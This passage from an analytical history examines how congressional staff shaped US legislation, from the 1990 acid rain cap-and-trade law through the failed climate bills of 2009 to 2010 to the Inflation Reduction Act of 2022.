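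By November 2026 the House and Senate armed services committees had each proposed a smaller measure alongside their versions of the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House committee wanted a Pentagon report that would include the department's work on arms control, and the Senate committee wanted a briefing on ways to reduce nuclear and space risks with Russia and China. Members had also held several hearings, and the National Security Working Group still existed and could send observers to any negotiations. On November 19 Trump and the Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, so the group may again have negotiations to observe.

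Congressional aides could not have kept New START in force, because the treaty did not allow a second extension and only the two presidents could agree to keep its limits or negotiate another treaty. But an aide who remembered why the Senate had asked for the information in the reports could have drafted a clause requiring it whether or not the treaty was in force. Congress had known the expiry date since 2021 and could have added the clause to an annual defense authorization act, which requires neither Russia's consent nor a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

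## 1989 to 2010: from acid rain trading to the failed climate bills

In 1990 Congress passed a law to reduce acid rain that let power companies buy and sell permits to pollute, a method called cap and trade. Over the next twenty years, aides and outside specialists adapted it to the gases that cause climate change. The House passed one of their bills in 2009, but the Senate passed none. These failures are a better test of staff work than the end of New START, because no foreign government had to agree and the method already had a good record.

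### How cap and trade works

Under cap and trade, a government limits the total pollution from a group of sources, such as power plants. It issues permits for that total, usually one per ton, and each plant must hand in enough permits to cover what it emits. Plants can buy permits from one another.

Suppose two power plants each emit 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. The government caps their combined emissions at 12,000 tons and gives each plant 6,000 permits. Plant A can remove up to 8,000 tons at $200 a ton, perhaps by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B needs equipment that would bring its cost to $600 a ton.

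| | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A removes | 4,000 tons for $0.8 million | 8,000 tons for $1.6 million |
| Plant B removes | 4,000 tons for $2.4 million | nothing |
| Total cost of cleanup | $3.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Remaining emissions | 12,000 tons | 12,000 tons |

With trading, Plant A removes 4,000 tons more than it has to and sells its spare permits to Plant B for $400 each. B pays $1.6 million for the permits instead of spending $2.4 million on cleanup. The sale covers A's entire cleanup bill. Each owner is $800,000 better off than without trading. Any price between $200 and $600 would leave both better off, and the price only determines how they split the saving.

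The cap fixes total emissions no matter who gets the permits at the start, but the owners care a great deal about who does. At $400 each, the 12,000 permits are worth $4.8 million, three times the cost of the cleanup. A government can auction the permits and keep the money, or give them away. Much of the later bargaining over climate bills was about who would get free permits.

Trading suits carbon dioxide better than sulphur dioxide in one respect, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. The harm from sulphur dioxide depends partly on location, since people who live near Plant B still breathe some of the 10,000 tons it emits.

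### More than 70 bills and no law

Acid rain forms when sulphur and nitrogen oxides react in the air and fall to earth in rain, snow or dust. In the 1980s much of this pollution came from Midwestern power plants and damaged lakes and forests in the Northeast and Canada. *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (McCauley, Barron and Coleman, 2008) counts more than 70 acid rain bills introduced before 1989, none of which passed.

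President Ronald Reagan's administration opposed action, but the dispute was also regional. Midwestern legislators of both parties defended the mines that produced high-sulphur coal and the utilities that burned it. In 1977 their allies had won a rule requiring every new power plant, whatever coal it burned, to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Utilities then had less reason to switch to cleaner western coal, and some kept old plants running because the rule did not cover them.

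Most of the failed bills would have held every coal plant to limits based on the same technologies, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *What Environmental Protection Owes George H.W. Bush*. A plant like B in the example would have had to pay for its own cleanup, so the bills looked expensive for the modest cuts they offered.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a group that looked for allies in business, promoted trading as a solution. In May 1988 two of its board members, Teresa Heinz and Wren Wirth, walked in Central Park with Wirth's husband Tim, a Democratic senator from Colorado. They doubted that either presidential candidate would deal seriously with the environment. Teresa's husband John, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, joined them for coffee, and the two senators later sponsored Project 88, a study of how to use economic incentives against pollution.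 McCauley and colleagues judged that the project failed to shape the campaign debate, which was its original aim. But after the election, aides to the new president, George H. W. Bush, took up its proposal on acid rain.

Bush had promised during the campaign to cut the pollution that causes acid rain, a deliberate break with Reagan. In June 1989 he proposed a broad revision of the Clean Air Act that included permit trading.

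### Title IV and Joseph Goffman

The acid rain programme became Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. It capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at roughly half the 1980 level, starting with the largest and dirtiest plants in 1995 and adding most of the others in 2000. The government gave owners nearly all the emission permits free, based on how much fuel each plant had burned in the past. Owners could save unused permits for later years. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously. An owner without enough permits paid $2,000 for each excess ton and had to make up the shortfall the following year.

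Joseph Goffman was associate counsel to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 1989 and 1990. The Environmental Law Institute's *Joseph Goffman* describes him as "chiefly responsible" for developing and drafting Title IV. Harvard Law School, which later hired him, and the environmental group EWG (2026), which interviewed him, both call him its author. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Biography of Joseph Goffman* says only that he worked "extensively" on it and other parts of the law. Institutions write such biographies to introduce a colleague or guest, so they are weak evidence of who wrote a particular clause, but they agree that he had a large part in the drafting.

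Others had a claim to the idea. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Acid Rain Cuts Hold Important, Affordable Lessons For Global Warming* names Goffman and the fund's economist Dan Dudek as co-authors of the original proposal. Goffman was directing the Harvard programme when it published a tribute to Bush that gave the president the decisive role. According to the tribute, Congress was reluctant to accept trading at first, and Bush persuaded legislators that it would allow deeper cuts at lower cost. He also kept Bob Dole and other Senate Republicans in the negotiations while working with George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader. This account is more credible because the programme had reason to emphasise its own director's role instead.

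According to the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, the Senate passed its bill by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21. Given those margins and President Bush's support, Congress would very probably have passed an acid rain law without Goffman. He also joined the committee only in the year Bush made his proposal, so he had not kept the idea alive in Congress during the stalemate. His most likely contribution was to the details that decide whether a permit market works, such as who gets permits and how the government checks emissions. He then spent 1991 at the EPA overseeing the first draft of the trading rules, which gave him a role few aides get in filling the gaps of a law they helped write.

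The programme cut emissions by more than the law required and cost less than expected. An article in *Yale Environment 360* gave estimates of $500 million to $2 billion a year for the costs and $59 billion to $116 billion for the benefits. Most of the benefits came from less heart and lung disease, rather than less acid rain, because people breathed in fewer of the fine particles that sulphur dioxide helps to form.

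### McCain-Lieberman and Lieberman-Warner

The acid rain law made cap and trade respectable among environmentalists and some companies, and Goffman worked on wider uses for it at EDF from 1992 to 2004. Climate change was a harder problem because nobody sold a cheap device for removing carbon dioxide from smoke, whereas utilities in 1990 could already buy scrubbers or low-sulphur coal. The acid rain law also covered only power plants, while a cap on the whole economy would raise the price of nearly everything that used coal, oil or gas.

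Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican, got the first Senate vote on such a cap in October 2003. Their Climate Stewardship Act lost 55 to 43. Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, noted in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that six Republicans had supported it and ten Democrats, from states that depended on fossil fuels, had opposed it. A revised version lost 60 to 38 in 2005.

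Goffman was still at EDF in 2003, so he cannot have drafted the first bill as a Senate aide. He was environmental counsel and legislative director in Lieberman's office from 2005 to 2008. The EPA's biography of him lists both the McCain-Lieberman and the Lieberman-Warner bills among his work there, which shows that he worked on the later bills but not which provisions he wrote.

The second of these bills had a new Republican sponsor, John Warner of Virginia, and got further. In December 2007 it became the first climate bill to get through a congressional committee, according to *Comprehensive Federal Legislation to Regulate Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mounteer, 2009). On June 2, 2008, the Senate voted 74 to 14 to begin debate. The committee's chair, Barbara Boxer of California, offered a revised text, and on June 4 Republicans insisted that a clerk read all of it aloud, which took eight hours.

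Senate rules require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. The June 6 vote to end debate was 48 to 36, 12 short of the 60 needed. Supporters said six absent senators would have joined them, which would have raised their total only to 54. The bill's leaders withdrew it, and senators never voted on the amendments that might have shown which changes would win more support.

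Lieberman was the constant figure in these bills, which all kept the basic design of an economy-wide cap with tradable permits. Among the aides, Goffman has the clearest link to 1990. He moved to Boxer's committee in 2008 and to the EPA in 2009, so he had left Congress before the last and most serious Senate attempt. By then he had spent about six years on Senate staffs and twelve at EDF. Like Paul Leventhal in the 1970s, he built much of his expertise outside Congress.

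### The House bill of 2009

Both presidential candidates in 2008, Barack Obama and McCain, supported cap and trade. Democrats won the White House and larger majorities in both chambers, and Obama's first budget counted on income from selling permits. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened, and supporters had a proposal ready. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups including EDF, had spent two years negotiating a blueprint for a bill, which it published in January 2009.

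Henry Waxman of California, who had fought for acid rain controls in the 1980s, now chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He wrote the bill with Edward Markey of Massachusetts. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continued Markup of H.R. 2454, American Clean Energy and Security Act* (2009), the record of a session on amendments, lists more than twenty aides for the majority alone. Phil Barnett was staff director, Greg Dotson chief environmental counsel and Lorie Schmidt senior counsel for air quality and climate change. Michael Goo was another counsel, and one employee was on loan from the EPA. Goffman is not on the list. The list does not include length of service, so it cannot show how far the bill depended on aides with many years in Congress.

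In *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves* (Reilly and Bogardus, 2016), Barnett said the staff worked on the bill seven days a week for six months. The bill was about 1,400 pages long. It would have set a declining limit on greenhouse gas emissions through 2050, including a cut to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020, and created a market in emission permits.

The sponsors gave away most of the early permits, and so gave up much of the income that Obama's budget had counted on. The free permits protected companies and their customers from sudden costs. Industries that competed with foreign producers received rebates, and Markey recalled offering the coal industry billions of dollars for technology to capture carbon. Some of these terms began in USCAP, where Skocpol thought companies and environmental groups had bargained unequally. A company could help write the blueprint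 while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups needed an agreement more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions on free permits and on offsets, which let a polluter pay for reductions elsewhere instead of cutting its own emissions.

The deals covered more than permits. Farmers could earn money from offsets by storing carbon in soil or reducing gases from animal waste, and the sponsors' draft had the EPA decide which projects qualified. Collin Peterson, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, wanted the Agriculture Department to decide, and the sponsors agreed. The bill also required utilities to get a share of their power from renewable sources. At the session on May 20, the Republican Cliff Stearns proposed excluding existing nuclear plants from the total used to calculate that share. A utility that sold 100 units of electricity,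 20 of them from existing nuclear plants, would then have needed renewable sources for 20 percent of 80 units instead of 100. Waxman replied that he had already reached a compromise with members that excluded only new nuclear plants. Fred Upton, another Republican, suggested that Democrats negotiate with Republicans too.

The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans for it. Four switched votes would have defeated it, so several of the bargains may have been essential. The committee's aides had to combine them in one text. But an aide to Markey told the journalist Eric Pooley that the bill would not have passed without the White House, which helped secure the last votes.

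Dotson later said the sponsors made concessions to industry because they hoped that "if you got businesses on, you got Republicans on". Companies did give their support, but this did not win over most Republicans.

### Kerry, Graham and Lieberman

The aides' side of the Senate effort is unusually well documented. Ryan Lizza reconstructed the effort for the *New Yorker* in *As the World Burns* (2010), partly from the aides' recollections and e-mails. Because they talked to him, his account may make them seem more important than they were in the negotiations.

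Lieberman first planned another bill with McCain, who faced a possible primary challenge from the right and backed out in February 2009. That spring and summer, Lieberman and his aides met forty senators or their staffs. After each meeting Danielle Rosengarten, now his climate aide and the newest member of his staff, wrote down the one thing the senator wanted most. Evan Bayh of Indiana, whose state got 94 percent of its electricity from coal, kept holding up a map of the states that depended on coal.

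Rosengarten had also been drafting subsidies for nuclear power with Matthew Rimkunas, who worked for Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Rimkunas told her that Graham would have supported Lieberman's 2007 bill if it had included the language they had just written. Over lunch in August, she told this to Kathleen Frangione, the climate aide to John Kerry of Massachusetts. Within days Kerry and Graham were meeting to plan a joint article in the *New York Times*, and Lieberman soon joined them.

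This is the clearest case in the climate bills of aides changing what happened, because Kerry and Graham barely knew each other and had little reason to talk. But it did not depend on long service. Rosengarten was new to Lieberman's office and learned about Graham by working closely with another senator's aide. Her more experienced predecessors had apparently missed him, though one more vote would not have saved the 2008 bill.

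The three senators first tried to win over Republicans one at a time. George LeMieux of Florida privately sympathised but told them in December that he could not be associated with the bill. Olympia Snowe of Maine kept making new requests and never promised her vote. Early in 2010 the senators turned to the industries that had influence with Republicans. Rosengarten and two lobbyists for the Chamber of Commerce wrote a clause that would stop the EPA from regulating carbon separately. The oilman T. Boone Pickens got subsidies for natural-gas vehicles written into the bill.

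Three oil companies objected to buying permits at prices that changed daily. They proposed paying a fee on each gallon of fuel instead, based on the average permit price over the previous three months. In return, the rest of the industry would not attack the bill for about six weeks. In early April someone at the Congressional Budget Office warned Kerry that its economists would call the fee a tax, so the senators replaced it with permits sold at a stable price.

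Meanwhile, the White House had given away much of what the senators planned to trade for votes. It proposed $54.5 billion in nuclear loan guarantees in February, and on March 31 it opened new areas to offshore drilling without telling the senators. On April 15, Fox News, citing administration officials, reported that the White House opposed Graham's plan for a higher gas tax. The fee it called a gas tax had not been Graham's idea, and the senators had already dropped it. Conservative groups in South Carolina began a campaign against him.

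Graham now demanded $8 billion for highways in exchange for staying. Rosengarten asked for five minutes, and she and a colleague found the money in the spreadsheet where they tracked the bill's costs. On April 22 the electric utilities' trade association asked for another $1 billion in free permits and a three-year delay in the start of trading. The senators accepted almost all of it within minutes, over their aides' protests.

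That same day Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, said he wanted to take up immigration first. Graham had asked him to publicly support the new terms for the oil companies, but Reid promised only to review them. Graham left the talks on April 24. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had sunk in the Gulf of Mexico two days before, and Kerry and Lieberman were left with a bill that expanded offshore drilling during a huge oil spill. They cut it back to cover only utilities, but no Republican joined them, and Reid gave up in July.

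Graham's departure ended the negotiations, but the bill was probably never close to passing. Four days before Graham left, Kerry assured the White House that five Republicans, including LeMieux and Snowe, would vote for it. The Democrats and their allies held 59 seats, but several of their senators were going to vote no.

### Was the strategy wrong?

Daniel Weiss of the Center for American Progress, a think tank that supported the bill, thought Lizza had paid too much attention to individual mistakes. In *Anatomy of a Senate Climate Bill Death*, Weiss (2010) blamed the recession, united Republican opposition and money from oil and coal companies. Unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009 and was higher in 2010, and Congress had never passed a major environmental law in a year when it was above 7.7 percent. There are few such laws to compare, but the recession certainly helped opponents who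 warned of lost jobs. Weiss also cited the more than $500 million that utilities and oil and gas companies spent on lobbying in 18 months. That figure is a weaker measure of opposition than he implied, because it includes utilities that supported the House bill.

Skocpol looked for the explanation in how the supporters had organised. In *Naming the Problem* she compared the climate campaign with the one for Obama's health care law, which Congress passed in March 2010 during the same recession and with the same president. Her argument ran as follows:

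1. Both campaigns prepared detailed proposals years ahead and bargained with the industries concerned.
2. The health campaign also had Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups that worked in dozens of states with a budget of $47 million. Its members had agreed on specific goals and could put pressure on their own representatives.
3. The climate campaign relied on USCAP to settle the terms and on advertising to win general approval. The advertisements promised jobs and energy security but gave families little idea of what the bill would do for them. In May 2009 only 24 percent of Americans told pollsters that they understood what cap and trade meant.
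4. Republican politicians had meanwhile moved to the right, and conservative activists could punish those who compromised. Winning over company executives did not protect a senator from these activists.
5. When both bills were in trouble in early 2010, the health network kept pressing legislators to finish. No comparable network existed for climate.

Skocpol partly acknowledged a weakness in this comparison. Health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, while the climate bill needed Republicans because it was always going to lose Democrats from coal and oil states. Health reform's national network may therefore have mattered less to its success than its easier task. The Washington negotiators she interviewed also dismissed the health network's efforts, though she thought they underrated the network.

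Pooley had written a book about the climate campaign and then gone to work for EDF. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, he argued that USCAP was the main reason the House bill had passed and that its members had never expected it to succeed alone. They had sought out unions, veterans and religious groups, but those alliances were weak. He called this a failure of execution, not strategy, and blamed Obama for putting health care first. David Roberts, a journalist who had covered the campaign, agreed with most of Skocpol's analysis in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*. But he thought that if the recession had come at another time or the Senate had needed only 51 votes, the bill would have passed and people would have praised the USCAP strategy.

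Budget reconciliation offered a way around the 60-vote rule. It lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority, with strict limits on what they can contain, and Democrats used it for the final changes to the health law. Joe Romm, a climate writer who supported the bill, argued in Grist that failing to secure reconciliation for climate was the biggest mistake of all. Reid had raised the possibility in March 2009 with Fred Krupp, EDF's president, and Jim Rogers, who ran the utility Duke Energy, but they argued against it. Rogers saw the need for 60 votes as insurance that the bill would suit his company.

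Skocpol, in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, replied that this route had never really been open. In April 2009 more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted with Republicans to rule it out for climate legislation. Many of these Democrats came from states that used a lot of coal, and they did not want a simple majority to be enough to pass the bill. Another post-mortem, in Grist (2010), partly blamed the administration for not reassuring these senators about the cost to their states before the budget vote.

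Her reply is hard to rebut. Dozens of Democrats were content to keep the filibuster in place for this bill in 2009, so it was not blocking a united party. An organised public might have changed some of their minds, but only if it was strong in Indiana and West Virginia as well as Massachusetts and California. Pooley, who had travelled to some of the states during the campaign, thought conditions there were not right for that kind of organising. Polling supports his view. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans to rank 21 issues in January 2010, climate change came last.

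### What the drafters could not supply

In return for the aides' concessions, the Chamber of Commerce agreed not to oppose the Senate bill, and the utilities promised a supportive statement. These commitments fell short of votes, and they could not protect a Republican from a primary challenger, the danger that had driven off McCain and LeMieux. A skilled drafter could lower the bill's cost to South Carolina, but Graham's critics at home were angry that he was working with Kerry at all.

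In 1990 Bush had done the persuading that no aide could do. He was a Republican president asking Republican senators to support their own party's plan, and the programme covered only one industry. Twenty years later the bill's supporters had much more technical knowledge and about 15 years of results from Title IV, but no Republican leader was willing to make the same request. Better drafting might have kept the oil companies' fee from looking like a tax, but the bill would still have lacked the votes it needed.

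The work had some lasting value. Waxman pointed out that his law on tobacco regulation had taken 15 years to pass, and Goo still expected Congress to return to something like the 2009 bill. Markey claimed that Obama's later rule on carbon from power plants drew heavily on the bill. Goffman helped write that rule at the EPA, under the Clean Air Act he had helped amend in 1990.

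## 2010 to 2026: the climate law of 2022 and its partial repeal

Republicans won the House in November 2010 and closed the select committee on global warming that Edward Markey had chaired. Democrats did not hold the presidency and both chambers again until January 2021. In August 2022 they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which committed about $370 billion to clean energy and climate programmes over ten years. Three years later Republicans repealed a large part of it.

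The 2022 law took little from the text of the 2009 bill, since it set no limit on national emissions and created no market in permits. But some aides who had worked on the earlier bill had drawn conclusions from its defeat and came back for the next attempt.

### The aides between 2010 and 2020

Ana Unruh Cohen, who has a doctorate in earth sciences, joined Markey's House office in 2001 on a one-year science fellowship, much as Leonard Weiss had joined John Glenn's. She left in 2004 for the Center for American Progress and returned in 2007 as deputy staff director of Markey's select committee, where she worked on the 2009 bill. After the committee closed, she worked for the Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee, followed Markey to the Senate in 2013, and then became a lobbyist for the Natural Resources Defense Council. In 2019 she became staff director of the new House Select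 Committee on the Climate Crisis. Hill Heat's *Former Waxman-Markey Staffers Ana Unruh Cohen and Alison Cassady Hired* notes that her deputy had also worked on the 2009 bill, for Henry Waxman. Unruh Cohen left Congress twice while Republicans held the House and returned each time after Democrats had won it.

Kenneth DeGraff stayed on the House staff for 18 years without a break. He worked for Representative Mike Doyle of Pittsburgh and then spent 12 years advising Nancy Pelosi, the leader of the House Democrats, on climate and technology. For the first eight of those years she led the minority. In MCJ's podcast interview *Crafting Landmark Climate Legislation with Russell Kenneth DeGraff* (2024), he said of that time, "You lose every day." He helped defend President Barack Obama's rules in hundreds of votes on amendments to spending bills, and tried to learn what he would need to know if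 Democrats won a majority.

DeGraff had also worked on the 2010 health care law in Doyle's office. He thought Democrats had lost months trying to win over Republicans who never voted for it, and that they could not explain a law's benefits to voters until it had passed. So his first aim on climate was to get Democrats to agree among themselves quickly.

During his eight years working for Senator Jeff Merkley, Adrian Deveny was a central negotiator on the 2016 overhaul of the chemical safety law. He moved to the office of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, in 2019, according to Axios's February 2023 list of influential energy aides. Gerry Petrella had worked for Schumer since about 2008 and was his policy director for eight years, covering every subject, not just climate.

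### Why they gave up on carbon pricing

By 2018 Schumer's office was planning for a year when Democrats might control both Congress and the White House. In his first on-the-record interview about his time there, Petrella recalled that the party had been through "the wars over cap and trade" and had settled on tax credits and grants (Dumain, 2023, *Q&A*). The government would pay companies to build clean power plants and factories instead of charging them for pollution.

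A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by the amount of the credit. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes two that Congress offered for renewable power before the 2022 law. One paid up to 2.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour a plant generated. The other covered 30 percent of the cost of building the plant, so the owner of a $100 million solar farm could save $30 million in tax. Both had expiry dates, but the 2022 law extended the credits, made them more generous and created successors open to any emissions-free source of electricity. In the Congressional Record, Senator Tom Carper credited Ron Wyden, who chaired the Finance Committee, with crafting the law's tax provisions.

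Such credits are weaker than a carbon price in that they make clean power cheaper without making coal power more expensive. However, the Treasury pays for them, so their cost does not appear on electricity bills. Each company that receives a credit also has a reason to defend it. These were large advantages after 2010, when senators from coal states feared higher prices at home.

Industry lobbyists, some of them former aides, did much to shape the credits. For *A behind-the-scenes look at how the Inflation Reduction Act came together*, Olano interviewed two people from one lobbying firm who had worked on a credit for factories that make solar panels, batteries and similar parts. The earliest House plans did not include the credit, and they said that both House aides and the White House needed some persuading. One of them, Mike Carr, had been senior counsel to the Senate Energy Committee.

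### What the work of 2019 and 2020 supplied

In 2019 Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat who had entered the Senate the year before, led the sponsors there of a bill called the Clean Energy Standard Act. It would have made electricity suppliers use more carbon-free power. Her energy aide was Pete Wyckoff, a forest ecologist who had taught biology and environmental studies in Minnesota for 15 years before coming to Washington on a fellowship in 2016. Neither the bill nor a 2020 report by a committee of Senate Democrats had any chance in a Republican Senate. But *Behind the Scenes in the Senate, This Scientist Never Gave Up*, an Inside Climate News profile of Wyckoff, describes the two together as a rough outline of the legislation that Democrats began writing in 2021.

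Unruh Cohen's committee did the same job in the House on a larger scale. It had no power to write bills, so its staff had to persuade the committees that did. In June 2020 the committee published a plan with 715 recommendations. By the end of 2022 the House had passed 438 of them and 314 had become law, according to the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Huffman Announces Natural Resources Staff Director for 119th Congress* (2025).

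Democrats calculated the 44 percent success rate, which sounds very high for a congressional report, and their total counts a minor recommendation the same as a major tax credit. It also covers several laws, including the bipartisan infrastructure law of 2021. DeGraff, who was not on the committee's staff, called the plan a roadmap for the committees that wrote the House bill. Axios' *Huffman hires experienced Dem staffer* (2025) makes the more modest claim that Unruh Cohen helped draw up many of the policies that ended up in the two laws.

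All this was what Kingdon calls softening up, and it took place only a year or two before the policy window opened. The aides had learned their trade in the years after 2010, when climate policy got little attention, but they wrote most of the usable material after 2018, when many Democrats were again demanding action.

### Budget reconciliation and the parliamentarian

The Senate elected in 2020 had 50 Democrats, nine fewer than when the bill of 2010 failed, and Vice President Kamala Harris could break ties. No Republican would vote for a large climate bill. Democrats therefore used budget reconciliation, which many of their own senators had ruled out for climate in 2009. It works roughly as follows:

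1. Both chambers adopt a budget resolution that tells certain committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts.
2. Those committees write their parts of the bill, and party leaders combine them.
3. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rules, reviews the text. Under the Byrd rule, named after Robert Byrd, every provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that change cannot be merely incidental to some other policy aim. Anything that fails needs 60 votes to stay in.
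4. Senators vote on amendments, often through the night, and then pass the bill by simple majority. Super (2022), in *The Parliamentarian’s Curious Definition of “Merely Incidental”*, pointed out that the parliamentarian also rules on which amendments senators may offer.

Under the Byrd rule, Smith's standard could not go into a reconciliation bill as a plain order to utilities, because such an order has little direct effect on the budget. Her office turned the standard into the Clean Electricity Performance Program, a $150 billion scheme to pay utilities that added clean power fast enough and charge those that did not. Bloomberg Government's *Democrats’ Clean Energy Plan Faces Skeptics On, Off the Hill* reported in September 2021 that she had structured the program to fit the rules.

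Petrella described the review as onerous. Aides wrote memos and held preparatory meetings, then argued over every line in front of the parliamentarian with Republican aides present. Extra credits for companies that used American parts were especially hard to get through, because the conditions attached to them looked like policy rather than budgeting.

The fee on waste methane from oil and gas facilities was easier to defend. It would start at $900 a ton for emissions in 2024 and reach $1,500 in 2026. Republicans challenged the committee's part of the bill on August 3, 2022, but even the fee's opponents expected it to survive because it raised money (Dillon, Sobczyk and Portuondo, 2022, *Methane fee likely to survive ‘Byrd bath,’ lawmakers say*). Senator Kevin Cramer thought the policy peculiar because companies would pay less as they cut their emissions, and the fee might eventually raise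 nothing. Carper, who chaired the committee, later announced that the parliamentarian had approved the methane programme (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *Chairman Carper Statement on Parliamentarian Guidance on EPW Title*).

DeGraff said that if the House bill covered anything under the jurisdiction of a committee outside the budget instructions, the whole bill could lose its protection from the filibuster, not just one clause. Party leaders had left out the committees on armed services and foreign relations, so the aides could not include climate aid for other countries. The Armed Services Committee's claim to Superfund, the toxic waste cleanup program, also raised questions. DeGraff credited Mary Frances Repko, Carper's staff director and a veteran of both chambers, with settling them.

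Experience helped most clearly here. The rules depend on decades of precedents that few people outside Congress have reason to learn, and a scientist's excellent proposal could fail because of which committee had jurisdiction.

### Keeping the forecast near 40 percent

Schumer's staff and outside experts also ran computer models to forecast how much the bill would cut emissions. Schumer wanted American emissions in 2030 to be more than 40 percent below their 2005 level and, by Petrella's account, kept asking for the latest figure. When senators removed a provision, the aides could see the forecast cut fall to 38 or 39 percent and look for a replacement.

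Deveny estimated in CSIS's *American Climate Leadership* (2024), a podcast with former aides from both sides of the negotiations, that emissions were already on course to fall by 26 to 28 percent, so the new laws accounted for perhaps 12 to 14 points of the 40 percent cut. President Joe Biden had promised a cut of at least 50 percent, so the country would fall short even if the aides met their 40 percent target.

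The forecast affected the negotiations because it let the aides compare provisions. After losing the electricity programme, Wyckoff proposed money for cutting emissions in heavy industry and larger sums for clean energy grants and loans. He kept in touch with university researchers who could estimate the effect of each change.

### Manchin's vote

Joe Manchin, who chaired the Senate Energy Committee, represented West Virginia, which produced coal and gas. On July 28, 2021, he and Schumer signed a memo stating Manchin's limit of $1.5 trillion for the whole reconciliation bill, which also covered health care, child care and much else. House Democrats were writing a bill for $3.5 trillion. Manchin also wanted the clean energy credits to include gas, coal and carbon capture. Politico revealed the memo at the end of September, according to *Dem divisions, Manchin demands highlight climate struggles*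 (2021), an article posted by Rep. Jared Huffman's office. By then, committee aides had spent two months drafting provisions for a total that Manchin had already rejected in writing.

In October Manchin told the White House he strongly opposed the Clean Electricity Performance Program, as Axios' *Key clean power provision likely won't survive in Dems' spending bill* (2021) reported. He objected to penalising utilities, and Democrats dropped the programme. Some proposed replacing it with a price on carbon, but that had little more success. The House passed its bill in November. On December 19 Manchin announced that he could not vote for it because he could not explain it in West Virginia.

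Smith started calling the aides who kept working "the Never Give Up Caucus" and named Wyckoff its founding member. Schumer reopened talks with Manchin in the new year. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and energy prices rose. Peter Stahley, then an aide to Manchin, recalled on the CSIS podcast that the war changed what Democrats could say to one another about energy. The war let Manchin present a climate bill as a way to secure American fuel supplies and manufacturing, an argument no aide could have made as forcefully in 2021.

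### The collapse and revival of July 2022

On July 13, the government reported that prices had risen 9.1 percent in a year. The next day Manchin's aides told Petrella that if the Senate had to act before its August recess, Manchin would support only the measures on prescription drugs. Petrella pleaded with them. He then arranged a video call with at least 100 Senate aides so that they would not learn of his decision from the news, and some of them were in tears.

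The Independent's *Basement talk, virtual handshake led to Manchin-Schumer deal* (2022), an Associated Press story, describes the following days. Senator Chris Coons advised Manchin to answer his critics by proposing the biggest package he could support. The economist Lawrence Summers spoke to him about inflation. Fortune (2022) also reported lobbying by Bill Gates and Collin O'Mara, who ran the National Wildlife Federation. On Monday, July 18, Manchin made a new offer and met Schumer in a windowless basement room at the Capitol. The size of the offer surprised Schumer's team.

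Schumer and Manchin clearly reached agreement on July 27, 2022, although Inside Climate News dates Manchin's announcement to July 22. Manchin's own statement, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Manchin Supports Inflation Reduction Act Of 2022* (2022), is dated July 27, and the Associated Press also reports that the two men settled the final terms that day. In Senate Democrats' *Joint Statement From Leader Schumer And Senator Manchin*, they promised to send the text to the parliamentarian that evening.

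Very few people knew that talks had resumed. Wyckoff went out for drinks that month with other aides who had worked on the bill, and later learned that some of them had known and kept quiet. DeGraff had no inside information either, but he told despairing colleagues that there was still time. He reasoned that Manchin would not have hired such capable climate and energy aides unless he wanted a law.

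DeGraff also thought that Manchin's apparent withdrawal was useful. Republicans had been withholding votes from a separate bill on computer chips and science while Democrats pursued reconciliation. Once the climate bill seemed dead, enough of them supported the chips bill for the Senate to pass it on July 27, hours before Manchin and Schumer announced their agreement. Manchin may have welcomed that result, but there is little evidence that he planned it. If he did plan it, the distress of Schumer's aides suggests he had not told them.

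Manchin got many concessions. The law increased payments for carbon capture, and Democratic leaders promised him a separate bill to speed up permits for energy projects, including a gas pipeline through West Virginia. Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona then got changes to the taxes that would pay for the law. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 on August 7, and the House passed it 220 to 207 on August 12, according to Ballotpedia's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022*.

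Manchin determined whether a climate law would pass, when, and how large it would be. Any other Democratic senator could also have stopped it, but none was prepared to do so over climate. Manchin and Schumer could finish a 725-page bill in the nine days between the basement meeting and the announcement because aides had been drafting and revising its parts for more than a year, and many of those parts had already been through a version of the parliamentarian's review. If the aides had stopped work in December, as they had good reason to, Manchin's offer would probably have come too late for a vote before the recess. Democrats might have tried again in September, though Manchin had already changed his mind more than once.

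### Did Wyckoff need twenty years?

Wyckoff had worked in Senate offices for between five and six years when the law passed. Smith credits him with helping to secure "direct pay", which lets towns, schools and charities collect clean energy credits as cash. They would otherwise get nothing because they pay no income tax. Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton engineer who advised on the bill, called him one of the few Senate aides who never gave up. So a person can have a substantial effect on a major law without a long career in Congress.

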